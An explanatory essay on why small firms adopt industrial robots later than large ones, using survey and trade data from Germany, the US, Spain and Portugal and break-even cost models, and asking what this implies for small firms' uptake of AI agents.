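# Why small firms adopt automation late and what that predicts for AI

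## Small firms, robots and AI agents: what is compared and how adoption is counted

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. In most countries with data, small firms adopt it later and less often than large ones. Economists have studied this pattern closely for industrial robots, and it now matters for AI agents, a newer technology that a firm can start using without clearing floor space or putting up a safety fence. Agents might spread quickly through small firms if those firms held back from robots for reasons specific to robots, but might not if the reasons come from being small. Distinguishing between these explanations requires careful definitions, because researchers differ on what counts as small, what counts as a robot, and what it means for a firm to use one.

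### Small firms, plants and size limits

The European Commission's *SME definition* classes a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet total of at most €10 million. Micro firms have fewer than 10 employees, and medium-sized firms have fewer than 250. Together, the three classes make up the small and medium-sized enterprises, or SMEs. Below, "small firm" means one with fewer than 50 employees, unless a study uses a different cutoff, which is then given with its figures.

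American definitions of a small firm are much looser. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, research usually defines a small business as an independent business with fewer than 500 employees, while government programmes set other limits by industry. *Manufacturing in America* (Berger, Sanneman and colleagues, 2020) reports that 98.4% of US manufacturing plants have fewer than 500 employees, and that these plants employ 43% of the sector's workers. An American finding about small and mid-sized manufacturers may therefore describe a factory with 300 people and its own engineering department, which a European statistician would class as large.

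A plant is also different from a firm. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Glossary* defines an establishment, such as a plant, shop or office, as a single physical location where business goes on. An enterprise is all the establishments under common ownership or control. The glossary uses "firm" for something in between, the establishments of one owner in the same industry and area, but most economists use it to mean the whole company. A 40-person plant that belongs to a car-parts multinational counts as small in a survey of plants, yet it can call on the parent's engineers and budget. To account for this, the Commission's rules may require a company inside a larger group to add the group's staff to its own.

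A company can also move robots between its plants. Berger and colleagues visited a multinational's division in Pennsylvania that had once used robots. When demand for the parts fell, the company moved the job and the robots to another division, so the plant stopped using robots while the company continued to use them.

### Robots, integrators and agents

The International Organization for Standardization defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts robots by that definition. A bottle-capping machine is automatic, but it doesn't qualify because it can't be reprogrammed for a different task, such as welding.

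CNC machines, which are computer-controlled tools that cut material along several axes, are hard to classify. A robot can do the same milling, but its owner can change the tool at the end of its arm and have it pick up and place parts instead. Berger and colleagues left CNC machines out of their count on the advice of roboticists at MIT. This affected the tally because several of the companies they visited had recently bought advanced CNC machines.

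Surveys define robots differently. The German definition, described in Plümpe and Stegmaier's *Micro Data on Robots from the IAB Establishment Panel* (2022), covers any automated machine with more than one axis or direction of movement, including service robots but excluding CNC machines. The 2019 US survey, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation*, asked about reprogrammable, multipurpose machines that carry out a complex set of actions automatically, and its wording doesn't mention axes.

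A collaborative robot, or cobot, is usually smaller and cheaper than a conventional industrial robot and is designed to work beside people without a safety cage. The IFR describes features such as rounded contours, padding, and joint sensors that limit force if the arm touches someone.

An integrator is a company that designs, installs and programs robots or software for the firm that will use them. Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrators and Robot Adoption* that integrators exist because robot manufacturers lack the staff to adapt their machines to every customer's needs.

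An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools and accounts that someone has given it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, uses investing to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A language model can describe a strategy, while an agent can place the trades. The study distinguishes between an agent's autonomy (how far it works without outside direction), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its "action space" (the set of things it can do in the world). An agent's tools determine its action space. An agent with access to a firm's calendar can move meetings, and if the firm also gives it the bank login, it can move money without being any more intelligent.

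*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, applies a similar test. It includes only systems that have write access to a computer and can choose their tools, which excludes systems that only converse. Business surveys have been less exact. Until late 2025, the main US survey question listed "virtual agents" as one example of AI, alongside machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm that answered yes could have meant any of them.

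### Whether a firm uses a technology, and how much

Economists separate the extensive margin, whether a firm uses a technology at all, from the intensive margin, how much of it the firm uses. The German questionnaire covers both. Interviewers asked managers whether the plant had used robots in the past five years and, if so, how many in each year from 2014 to 2018. The amount of AI a firm uses is harder to measure, and surveys have tried counting days of use and hours per week. Neither measure shows whether staff occasionally open a ready-made tool (basic use) or the firm has built the technology into its own processes and systems (deep use).

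A yes-or-no question about AI use favours large firms because they have more employees who might use it. Suppose that each employee at every firm has a 5% chance of using some AI tool at work, independently of the others. The chance that a firm with *n* employees has at least one user is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for 10 employees and nearly 100% for 500. The survey would show a wide gap between small and large firms even though their employees were equally likely to use AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, warns of this effect: large firms are more likely to answer yes, while the technology may matter less to their business.

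### Counting firms or counting workers

Adoption rates also depend on the denominator. In an economy of 100 firms, for example, 90 might have 10 employees each and 10 might have 500 each.

| | Firms with 10 staff | Firms with 500 staff | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Firms that adopt | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Workers | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| Workers at adopting firms | 90 | 3,000 | 3,090 |

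The firm-weighted rate is the share of firms that use the technology, here 15%. The employment-weighted rate is the share of workers at those firms, here 3,090 out of 5,900, or about 52%. Both are correct, and a newspaper could report either as "AI adoption".

The employment-weighted rate responds much less to adoption by small firms than the firm-weighted rate does. If the number of small adopters doubles, from 9 to 18, the firm-weighted rate rises from 15% to 24%, but the employment-weighted rate rises only from 52% to 54%. One more large adopter would instead raise the employment-weighted rate from 52% to 61%. Comparing small firms with large ones is better done with the rates within each size class, 10% and 60% in the example, which neither overall rate shows.

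Employment in the real American economy is as concentrated in large firms as in the invented one. In Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and have about 27% of employment, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and have 56% of employment. In the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), John Haltiwanger, a University of Maryland economist who advises the Census Bureau on tracking AI, says that a startlingly high figure for AI use by American firms, which drew a lot of attention this year, was employment-weighted.

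Employment-weighted adoption rates can also be misread as the share of workers a technology affects. If a 500-person plant has a single robot, all 500 workers count in the numerator, including the accountants. The Census Bureau therefore describes its own worker-exposure figures as upper bounds on the number of workers the technology might affect.

### Adopting late and never adopting

The spread of a technology through a population of firms, which economists call diffusion, tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few firms adopt first, then adoption speeds up, and then it slows as fewer willing firms remain. One explanation is contagion, in which firms learn from others that already use the technology, so each adoption makes the next more likely until few firms are left to persuade. Another is that firms differ in how much they gain. A firm adopts when the saving exceeds the cost, and the saving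 is usually larger for a firm that produces more. As the technology gets cheaper or better, the minimum size at which adoption is worthwhile falls, so a few very large firms adopt first, then the many mid-sized firms, then the few smaller ones that remain.

A common formula for the curve is

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

where F is the share of firms that have adopted by year t, b sets the speed, m is the year in which half the eventual adopters have adopted, and K is the ceiling. Adopting late means a large m. Never adopting shows up in K: if K is 30%, seven firms in ten will do without the technology however long one waits.

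Early data are rarely enough to show whether firms will adopt late or never. Suppose two groups of firms adopt at the same speed, b = 0.3. In the first, every firm eventually adopts and the midpoint falls in year 20. In the second, only 30% ever adopt and the midpoint falls in year 16. After five years, adoption is about 1.1% in both groups. After ten, it is 4.7% in the first and 4.3% in the second, a difference smaller than the margin of error of many surveys. After thirty, it is 95% and just under 30%. A low rate among small firms today is compatible with either outcome, and the two call for different responses. Advice or a subsidy might help a late adopter adopt sooner, but a workshop that makes a different part every week may be right never to buy a robot.

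If most of the growth in purchases comes from first-time users rather than firms adding to what they have, the adoption curve is probably still climbing, though this is only a partial test. The IFR's *Who is Using Robots in Germany?* draws this inference from the German plant data. Nobody yet knows the shape of the curve for AI. Haltiwanger notes that earlier innovations spread slowly and that some people expect AI to be different, and adds, "I don't think we even know the answer fully to that question yet."

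### Where the figures come from

The most widely used robot statistics, those of the IFR, come from robot suppliers. They break down sales by country and industry but not by the size of the buyer, so researchers have had to use other data to determine whether small firms lag.

Business surveys are the obvious way to count adoption, but large ones covering robots are still rare, as *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2024) notes. Their serious weakness is that the results depend on how the question is worded. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stoped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured rate nearly doubled at once, though there is no sign that firms had suddenly changed what they did. The comparable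 European survey asks about eight named technologies and leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, which make up most firms in any economy.

Respondents also don't always know the answer. In the US survey, about one in ten answered "do not know" to the AI question. In Germany, a tenth of the robot-using plants could not say how many robots they had in 2018, and more than a fifth could not give a number for 2014. Missing answers were most common in the largest plants, so comparing robot numbers by plant size may well understate the lead of the large ones. Plümpe and Stegmaier's survey total for Germany, about 109,000 robots, is about half the IFR's 216,000. They attribute part of the difference to these missing answers and part to the IFR's assumption that a robot stays in service for 12 years. Some respondents in the car industry put it at three to five years.

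Customs records don't depend on anyone's memory. Industrial robots have their own codes in trade statistics, and economists have used them to identify robot-importing firms in France, Denmark and Canada. But a customs record lists the importer, who may not be the user. A small manufacturer that buys a Japanese robot from a local integrator doesn't appear, and neither does a German firm that buys a German robot. Reporting thresholds exclude more small buyers. In Hungary, a company had to report its purchases from other EU countries only once they passed about €300,000 a year, a threshold the authorities raised in 2017. Apart from the missing purchases of domestically made robots, these omissions mainly affect small firms, so customs data exaggerate how far small firms lag.

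Békés and colleagues got round this with Hungarian tax records, which list sales between domestic firms. They identified 352 integrators from trade directories, customs data and purchasing patterns, then looked up their customers. The tax records show the value of each sale but not what was sold, which might be a welding robot, a conveyor belt or a repair. The researchers assume that payments to integrators are for robots, because integrators are highly specialised, and they ignore purchases below €15,000 from one integrator in a year. When they dropped the five integrators with 500 or more employees, the kind most likely to sell many other things, the number of buyers fell by only 2%. Other sales by the largest integrators therefore can't have inflated the count much, but this check doesn't show whether the smaller integrators' customers were buying robots.

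Factory visits can reveal the reasons behind firms' technology decisions, which all these records lack. Between 2018 and early 2020, Berger and colleagues interviewed owners and senior managers at 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona, 34 of them with fewer than 500 workers. They asked what technology the company had bought in the past five years, what skills it needed, and what happened to the person who had worked the old machine. The sample is too small to yield a national adoption rate, and it was not random. More than half of the companies had taken part in an earlier MIT study, so they had stayed in business since then and were willing to admit researchers again.

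The reasons managers give for not adopting automation still need to be sorted by whether they are specific to robots or come from being a small firm. A gripper that fits only one shape of part is a problem for robots but not for software. An owner who cannot spare an afternoon to learn a new system will be just as short of time when the system is an AI agent. The expense of fitting a technology to a particular business is harder to classify, because it depends on both the technology and how much output the firm has to spread it over.

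## How far small firms lag in using robots

Germany is Europe's largest robot market, yet only 1.55% of its plants used robots in 2018, according to *Robot Adoption at German Plants*. In manufacturing, the share was 8.22%. Plants with robots were about four times as large as those without in the same industry and federal state. Surveys in the United States and Spain also find that larger firms are more likely to use robots. It is harder to establish whether smaller firms will eventually adopt them.

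### Robot use at German plants

The German figures come from questions that the researchers added to the 2019 wave of the IAB Establishment Panel, a yearly survey by the country's Institute for Employment Research. The answers covered 2014 to 2018 and came from 15,307 plants, 616 of which had used robots. The researchers weighted the answers to represent Germany's roughly two million employers.

Robots were most common in the plastics and motor vehicle industries, but only about 26% and 24% of plants there had them. Outside manufacturing, the share was 0.94%. Plants with robots still employed about 30% of all manufacturing workers, because many of these plants were large.

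The robots themselves were even more unevenly spread. The 5% of users with the most robots owned 52% of the national stock. In manufacturing, the median user had two robots, while the top tenth averaged 40 and the top fiftieth averaged 141. Plant size explains only part of this gap, since the top tenth also had far more robots per 1,000 employees. Counting users gives a plant with one robot arm the same weight as a car factory with hundreds, so it understates how far ahead the leading plants are.

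Cheaper robots narrow the size gap between plants with and without robots, but don't close it. In the survey, plants whose robots were all separated from staff by a cage, fence or similar device were 47% larger than other robot users, and plants whose robots had all cost more than €50,000 were 55% larger. Robot users in neither group were still about twice the size of plants with no robots. This is some evidence that cobots and other low-priced robots reach smaller plants, but robots were still uncommon there in 2018.

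### American firms by size

The 2019 Annual Business Survey covered more than 300,000 US firms in all sectors. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used its results and found that 2.0% of firms had used robots between 2016 and 2018. In manufacturing the share was 8.7%, close to the German figure, and the manufacturers that used robots employed 45% of the sector's workers.

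The researchers ranked firms by employment within narrowly defined industries. Among firms between the 50th and 75th percentiles, 1.7% used robots. The rate was three times as high, 5.1%, among the top 1%. The gap was proportionally smaller for dedicated equipment, the survey's term for machines that automatically carry out one fixed task, which 18.6% of the mid-ranked firms and 31.4% of the top firms used. It was also proportionally smaller for specialised software, at 39.6% and 67.4%.

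Ranking firms within industries avoids comparing a car maker with a bakery, but the percentiles don't correspond to fixed headcounts, so a firm in the top 1% of an industry of tiny businesses may be small. The averages also include many industries where hardly any firms use robots, which helps explain why adoption reached only 5.1% even among the largest firms.

A firm's industry mattered more than its size. When Acemoglu and colleagues modelled the use of five technologies, including robots, a firm's detailed industry accounted for 66% to 88% of the variation they could explain, and its size for 6% to 23%. A small firm in an industry where robots are common may therefore be more likely to use them than a large firm in an industry where they are rare.

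Leigh, Lee and Kraft report robot adoption rates by headcount from a smaller survey in *Disparities in Robot Adoption among U.S. Manufacturers*. In late 2018 they invited 8,100 manufacturing establishments with at least ten employees to take part, and 428 gave valid answers.

| Employees | Establishments | Share using robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 177 | 19.2% |
| 50–499 | 207 | 30.0% |
| 500 or more | 44 | 45.5% |
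| All | 428 | 27.1% |

The overall rate of robot use that Leigh and colleagues found is three times the Census Bureau's figure for manufacturing. Part of the difference arises because they left out the smallest plants and counted automated guided vehicles, which carry parts around a factory, as robots. The response rate was also only 5.3%, and plants with robots may have been keener to answer a questionnaire about them. When too few plants replied, the researchers added manufacturers from state advisory programmes, which are probably more interested in technology than most. The survey therefore likely overstates robot use. Its ranking by plant size is more trustworthy, because enthusiasm for the subject would distort it only if it affected large plants more than small ones.

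Leigh and colleagues conclude from the same survey that production volume and experience with technology predict robot use better than the number of employees does. In their basic model, a unionised car-industry plant with fairly high production volume had a 57% chance of using robots if it had 40 employees and a 72% chance if it had 300. A similar 40-person plant outside the car industry had a 31% chance. Adding production volume to the model weakened the effect of size. Adding other technologies, such as sensors and CNC machines, halved the original effect and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

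That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. A large plant may have sensors and CNC machines because it is large, so holding them constant could remove part of the effect of size. And with only 365 plants in the final model, the estimate of that effect is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the full effect found in the basic model.

Berger and colleagues visited factories and found few robots in small and mid-sized companies. One Ohio car-parts supplier had 105, but the other companies with fewer than 500 workers had bought a total of five robots in five years. Robots were scarce even in the large companies.

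### Whether size comes before robots

Robot users might be large because large firms buy robots, or because robots help firms grow. To separate the two, the German researchers took the plants that had no robots in 2014 and tested which of their characteristics in that year predicted adoption by the end of 2018. In simplified form, their equation is

A = α + β ln(E) + γX + industry + state + ε

where A is 1 if the plant adopted robots during those years and 0 if it didn't, E is its number of employees in 2014, and X stands for other characteristics, such as whether it exported. The industry and state terms ensure that the comparison is between similar plants, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Because A is either 0 or 1, β gives the change in the probability of adoption for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of employment.

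In manufacturing, a plant with 200 employees was about 5.5 percentage points more likely to adopt robots within four years than a plant with 20, with the fullest set of controls (β = 0.024, multiplied by a difference in log employment of 2.3). Across all sectors, the difference was about 1.8 points (β = 0.008), which is still substantial because only about 2.5% of plants in the sample adopted robots at all. Outside manufacturing, size had no clear effect once the regression included the full set of controls.

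Size was the most dependable predictor of robot adoption. Exporters were also 3 percentage points more likely to adopt robots than non-exporters of the same size. Manufacturing plants with a larger share of graduates were less likely to adopt them, perhaps because robots can take over less of their work. How efficiently a plant combined labour and capital made no detectable difference after controlling for size.

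These estimates rest on 184 adopters, 77 of which dated their first robot to 2018, the last year the questionnaire covered. Adoption may have jumped that year, or managers may have remembered recent purchases better. The pattern held when the researchers split the period into two-year windows, so errors in dating probably didn't create it. But a third factor could still explain it, such as an ambitious owner who both expands the plant and buys robots.

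In *Advanced Technology Adoption*, a follow-up to the American study, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues linked the survey answers to employment records from 1978 to 2018. Among establishments that opened between 1977 and 1984, those belonging to firms that used robots in 2016–2018 started out 24% larger than the others. They also grew faster until the late 1990s, before robots spread widely in the United States. As robots spread, the difference in growth shrank from 0.8% a year to 0.4%.

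These firms' lead in growth narrowed after they adopted robots, but it should have widened if robots had made them large. The researchers therefore favour the explanation that firms adopting robots were already large or growing. However, they don't know when each firm bought its first robot, and a few early buyers may have had robots before the 1990s.

Portuguese data avoid this problem because they include a date for each purchase. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm Size and Skill Groups*, identified firms that imported automation equipment, which includes robots as well as CNC machines, 3D printers, data-processing machines and networked industrial devices. In the year before adopting, these firms had an average of 52 employees, compared with 28 at other importing firms in the same industry and year. In all three countries, adopters were already larger before they adopted.

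### Late or never

If small firms are just adopting late, the share of firms using robots should keep rising, and later adopters should be smaller than earlier ones. Some of the evidence fits. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of German plants with robots rose from 5.2% to 8.2% in manufacturing and nearly doubled from 0.5% in other sectors. About 30% of the sample's 2018 users had adopted robots since 2014, and only two plants had stopped using them entirely.

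First-time users contributed very different amounts to the growth in the number of robots:

| German sector | Growth in robots, 2014–2018 | Points due to new users |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 44% | 13 |
| Outside manufacturing | 132% | 114 |
| Electrical equipment | 312% | about 260 |

Outside manufacturing, and in some manufacturing industries, most of the new robots went to plants that had never had one. In manufacturing as a whole, plants that already had robots in 2014 accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth, and in the car industry they accounted for most of it. It is therefore safer to infer that adoption is still spreading among warehouses and farms than among car plants.

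New users are also not necessarily small. The German regression implies that the newcomers were mostly the larger plants among those still without robots. Leigh and colleagues provide better evidence that robots are spreading to smaller employers. They compared early adopters, which had an average of 162 employees, with more recent ones, which averaged 48. The car industry accounted for a quarter of the early adopters but only 7% of the recent ones. However, the comparison includes just 26 recent adopters, and it uses employment in 2018, so some of the early adopters may have been smaller when they bought their first robot.

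Spain has the longest record. Cattaruzzo, Méndez-Ortega and Torrent-Sellens (2026), in *Robots, Firms, and Regions*, followed 4,767 manufacturing firms between 1990 and 2016 using a survey that repeatedly asked about robots. Medium-sized and large firms adopted robots first, and small firms followed. The share of small firms using robots rose but was still lower than that of larger firms in 2016.

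In German manufacturing, about 3% of the plants without robots acquired them over four years. If that rate never changed, about half of these plants would still have none after 80 years. This is not a forecast, because adoption often speeds up in its early phase, but manufacturers had already had several decades to consider the technology. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* cites American research that found 7.7% of plants in five manufacturing industries already used pick-and-place robots, which move parts from one spot to another, in 1988.

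American firms' survey answers suggest more strongly that small firms will never adopt robots, rather than adopt them late. The Annual Business Survey asked every firm, whether or not it used robots, what had limited its use of them, and firms could choose more than one factor.

| Factor limiting use of robots | Firms without robots | Firms with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to this business | 50% | 8% |
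| No limiting factor | 41% | 64% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Lacked access to capital | 1% | 7% |
| Lacked skilled people | 1% | 4% |
| Technology not mature | 1% | 4% |

About nine in ten firms without robots said either that robots didn't apply to their business or that nothing had held them back. Acemoglu and colleagues don't split these answers by firm size, but nearly all American firms are small, so the answers mostly describe small firms. They also cover every sector. Robots will probably never apply to a law office, and its answer does little to explain why a metalworking shop has no robot.

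Even a metalworking shop could mean several things by "not applicable". The owner may have found that no robot can do the job, or that a robot could do it but not profitably in such small quantities, or may never have looked into it. The first two reasons could disappear as robots improve or get cheaper. Firms with robots were more than twice as likely as those without to call them too expensive, presumably because they knew the full cost. Many firms without robots have never asked for a quote, so the 7% of them that called robots too expensive is probably an underestimate of how many would find the cost prohibitive.

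The American survey measured robot use at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether a firm bought its first robot in 1990 or 2018, or whether a firm without robots will buy one next year or never. Comparing size classes in a single year also misses movement between them. If a firm with 45 employees adopts robots and has grown to 54 by the time of the survey, it counts as a medium-sized user, which lowers the adoption rate among small firms. Distinguishing firms that adopt late from those that never adopt requires following the same firms over time, including those that close.

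The German data cover five years but come from a single round of interviews in 2019, so they leave out plants that had closed by then. The Portuguese data follow firms year by year to 2021. By that year, about 7% of firms had imported automation equipment, and these firms employed roughly 36% of workers. Robots were a marginal part of the imports, so the 7% isn't comparable with the German or American robot figures. Tiedtke describes the spread as slow, with imports falling sharply in the financial crisis and recovering only after 2013. Small firms made up most of the importers in any year because there are so many of them.

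The evidence suggests that some small firms will adopt robots late and others never will. In industries that already use robots, such as plastics, many small plants are probably late. Calling most small firms elsewhere late assumes they have a use for robots, but their managers don't see one.

### What the lag costs

The productivity gap between large and small American factories has widened. In the early 1970s, plants with more than 500 workers shipped about 22% more per employee than smaller plants did. By 2012 the difference was 96%, according to a preliminary analysis by Benjamin Armstrong that Berger and colleagues report.

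Robots can't account for most of the gap in shipments per employee between large and small plants. Shipments measure sales, not the value a plant adds, so a plant that assembles expensive purchased parts looks productive. Comparing all large plants with all small ones also mixes industries. Within detailed industries, Acemoglu and colleagues found a smaller gap in 2018: the top 1% of firms by size had about 26% higher sales per worker than mid-ranked firms. Differences in the use of the five technologies in their survey accounted for 16% of this gap, and for up to 30% of the gap between firms just below the top 1% and mid-ranked firms. These shares are correlations, and they may partly reflect well-run firms both selling more per worker and adopting more technology.

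In the Spanish study, Cattaruzzo and colleagues measured the gain from robots more directly by comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as location or reputation. In small firms, using robots was associated with about 3% higher labour productivity the following year. In medium-sized and large firms, the estimate was close to zero. The results were similar for total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labour.

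The small firms that bought robots were not a random selection, so their results don't show that other small firms are passing up the largest gains. If the fixed cost of a robot deters most small firms, those that buy one will tend to have an unusually good use for it, and their 3% gain will overstate what the next small firm would get. The study doesn't address this kind of self-selection. Comparing a firm with itself over time also can't separate the effect of a robot from that of a large new order that arrived at the same time and prompted the purchase. The finding does count against the idea that robots work only in big factories.

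The difference between small and large firms is larger for employment. Tiedtke tracked Portuguese firms from the year of their largest import of automation equipment and compared them with firms that had not yet automated. Employment in small firms rose by 19%, while total hours worked in larger firms fell by 30% within five years. The pattern held across industries and types of equipment.

After automation, hours worked rose by 9% at the average firm, because most of the firms were small. Hours fell by 17% when firms were weighted by the hours they worked before automating, because the large firms employed most of the people. Whether automation appears to create or destroy jobs therefore depends on the weighting, which may be why earlier studies disagreed.

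Hours in the two groups had followed similar paths before the purchases, so the small firms' later growth was not just the continuation of an earlier trend. But a big order could have led a firm to buy a machine and hire people in the same year. If the effect is real, a small firm that puts off automating gives up growth without protecting its workers' jobs, though a large firm that waits might protect them. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that firms that automate expand partly at their rivals' expense, so total employment would probably rise by less than employment at the adopting firms.

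## Installation costs and the output needed to recover them

A robot arm is only one piece of a working installation, which engineers call a work cell. The firm also needs a gripper, welding torch or other tool for the end of the arm, and fixtures that hold each part in the exact position the robot is programmed for. It needs conveyors or trays to bring parts in and take them away, a control system, often a camera, and a fence or screen to protect people nearby. An engineer has to design the layout and check that it is safe, a programmer has to write and test the movements, and the staff have to learn to run the cell. The firm also loses some production during this work.

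Managers told Berger and colleagues that the purchase price is about a quarter of the total cost of installing a robot. An engineer quoted in *A Robot In Time Saves*, an article from around 2014 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said the robot alone was relatively affordable and the time for programming and installation was the expensive part.

Much of the expense comes from the precision that robots need. *SMErobotics* (Perzylo, Rickert and colleagues, 2019) describes a European research project on robots for smaller manufacturers. In a fully automated line, engineers calibrate robots to within a millimetre and usually fix them rigidly to the ground, at considerable cost. A workshop that cuts its metal bars by hand isn't that precise, so the programmer has to allow for bars that are too long or out of place. This moves the cost from engineering to programming.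 A fenced cell also takes up more floor than a manual workbench, and firms often have to replace tools made for human hands with ones a robot can hold.

Spending continues after installation. For a cell in which a person and a robot work together, Perzylo and colleagues put operation at 63.4% of the lifetime cost and investment at 27.7%. Starting the project accounts for 4.3%, quality for 3.0%, and maintenance, repair and disposal for the remaining 1.6%. Operation includes training employees and paying outside programmers. If investment here means the full installed cost, and the robot is a quarter of that, the robot's price is only about 7% of the cell's lifetime cost. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources and the breakdown describes a single kind of cell.

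The breakdown also doesn't separate fixed costs from costs that rise with output. Electricity and the operator's wages grow with the number of parts and matter equally to small and large firms. A week of training costs the same whether the cell makes 5,000 parts or 500,000.

### The break-even output

A robot pays for itself if it saves more in a year than the installation costs in a year:

sQ > cI

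Here Q is the number of parts the firm makes in a year, s is the saving per part after running costs, and I is the total installed cost. The yearly charge, c, is the fraction of I that the firm must recover each year to get its money back with interest before the installation wears out. Dividing both sides by s gives the minimum output at which the firm should adopt:

Q* = cI / s

The charge depends on the interest rate r and the installation's working life of n years:

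c = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

At 8% interest and a life of five years, c is about 25%.

Suppose a robot costs €50,000, the installed system costs €200,000, and each part made with it saves €1. The yearly charge is 25% of €200,000, or €50,000, so the firm needs to make 50,000 parts a year to break even. To save €1 per part, it would spend €5 per part if it made 10,000 parts a year and 50 cents if it made 100,000.

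| Change | Installed cost | Parts needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | €200,000 | 50,000 |
| Robot at half price | €175,000 | 43,750 |
| Robot free of charge | €150,000 | 37,500 |
| Integration at half the cost | €125,000 | 31,250 |

Halving the price of the robot lowers the break-even output by only an eighth. Even a free robot would be a bad investment for a firm making 30,000 parts. Falling robot prices, which forecasts of rapid automation often cite, therefore help small firms less than one might expect unless integration also gets cheaper.

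Costs that recur every year regardless of output raise the threshold further. If the firm in the example also spends €10,000 a year on refresher training and a service contract, it needs to make 60,000 parts. A larger saving per part lowers the threshold, and wages aren't the only source of savings. In a Danish study of 846 manufacturers that Perzylo and colleagues cite, 84% named lower production costs as a major reason for investing in automation, 76% named fewer errors and 68% named less waste.

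Large firms have a further advantage if they can copy an installation. Suppose €60,000 of the €200,000 pays for design and programming that can be reused for identical cells. Ten cells would then cost €1.46 million, or €146,000 each, and each would break even at 36,500 parts, compared with 50,000 for a small firm's single cell.

Some managers of small firms seem to reason this way. The Danish Technological Institute, one of the project's members, interviewed 825 chief executives of small and medium-sized manufacturers in 2015. It found that 41% felt their production volume was too low to justify automation, and 56% felt their business could not use robots at all. Some may be wrong, because Perzylo and colleagues also found that decision-makers in these firms often can't predict what a robot system would cost.

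The project therefore built an online calculator. The user enters facts that any manufacturer would know, such as the weight of the product, how far it has to move and how many people do the job now. The calculator uses prices supplied by integrators to estimate the system's shortest, longest and most likely payback periods.

### Robot adoption in Spain

The break-even rule treats output as fixed, but a firm that cuts its costs can also lower its prices and sell more. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2019), in *Robots and firms*, use a model that allows for this. In the model, each firm makes a somewhat different product, so it can raise its price slightly without losing all its customers to competitors. Production consists of many tasks, and robots can replace workers in the simpler ones. Firms differ in productivity, meaning how much they produce from the same inputs.

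A simplified version shows why productive firms adopt first. A firm's yearly profit before fixed costs is

π = Bφ^(σ−1)

where φ is its productivity, B reflects the size of the market, and σ, which is greater than 1, measures how strongly customers respond to price. If robots divide the cost of making each unit by λ, profit rises by a factor of λ^(σ−1). The firm adopts if the increase exceeds the yearly fixed cost F:

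Bφ^(σ−1) × (λ^(σ−1) − 1) > F

With σ = 4 and λ = 1.1, robots cut unit costs by about 9% and raise profit by 33%, whatever the firm's size. A firm earning €100,000 a year would gain €33,000, which is less than the €50,000 yearly charge in the earlier example. A firm earning €1 million would gain €331,000, which more than covers the charge.

Koch and colleagues compared the model with a yearly survey of Spanish manufacturers with at least 10 employees, which covered about 5,500 firms between 1990 and 2016. Firms that adopted robots were larger and more productive than the others even before adopting them, and exporters were more likely to adopt than non-exporters. The researchers suggest that exporters adopt more because selling abroad lets them spread the cost over more output.

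In the survey of German plants, productivity made no detectable difference to adoption after controlling for size. This is largely consistent with the simplified model, in which productivity encourages adoption because productive firms sell more. Productivity should therefore add little once a regression includes size.

Among equally productive Spanish firms, those with a larger share of skilled workers were less likely to adopt robots. The model explains this by assuming that complex products require more skilled labour, which is harder to replace with robots. In the formula, λ is closer to 1 for these firms, so they gain less from robots at any size.

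Koch and colleagues compared changes at firms that adopted robots with changes at firms that didn't, giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand. Adopters' output rose by an estimated 20–25% within four years, and their employment by about 10%. The estimates also imply that when robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to one-half, firms without robots lose 10% of their jobs and a larger share of their output.

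If these estimates are right, waiting makes adoption harder for a firm just below the threshold. If a manufacturer making 45,000 parts a year loses a tenth of its orders to automated competitors, its output falls to 40,500, further from the 50,000 it needs. Falling integration costs could offset this, but only if they fall faster than the firm's orders. The job losses may also have other causes, such as import competition that hurts the weakest firms most.

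### Why plant size predicts adoption

The Spanish results fit the idea that large firms adopt robots because they can spread fixed costs over more output. But large, productive firms also have more cash, machines and experience, so showing that they adopt first doesn't establish which of these advantages matters.

Åstebro (2002), in *Noncapital Investment Costs and the Adoption of CAD and CNC*, tested four explanations for two older technologies: CNC machine tools and computer-aided design (CAD), software for drawing and modelling parts. "Non-capital costs" are everything a firm spends on adopting a technology apart from the equipment, such as training. The four explanations predict different things:

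| Explanation | Why large plants or firms would adopt first | What should predict adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading non-capital costs | Training and reorganisation cost much the same at any output | Non-capital costs and the size of the plant |
| Replacing old equipment | With more machines, one is more often due for replacement | The number and age of existing machines |
| Risk aversion | A failed project does less harm to a large company | The size of the whole company |
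| Learning | A company with several plants can pass on lessons from one to another | Experience and the number of plants |

Under the replacement explanation, larger plants have more opportunities to buy new technology because they replace machines more often, even if they have no cost advantage and their managers are no keener to adopt it. If each machine has a 10% chance of needing replacement in a given year, a plant with three machines has a 27% chance of replacing at least one, and a plant with 30 has a 96% chance.

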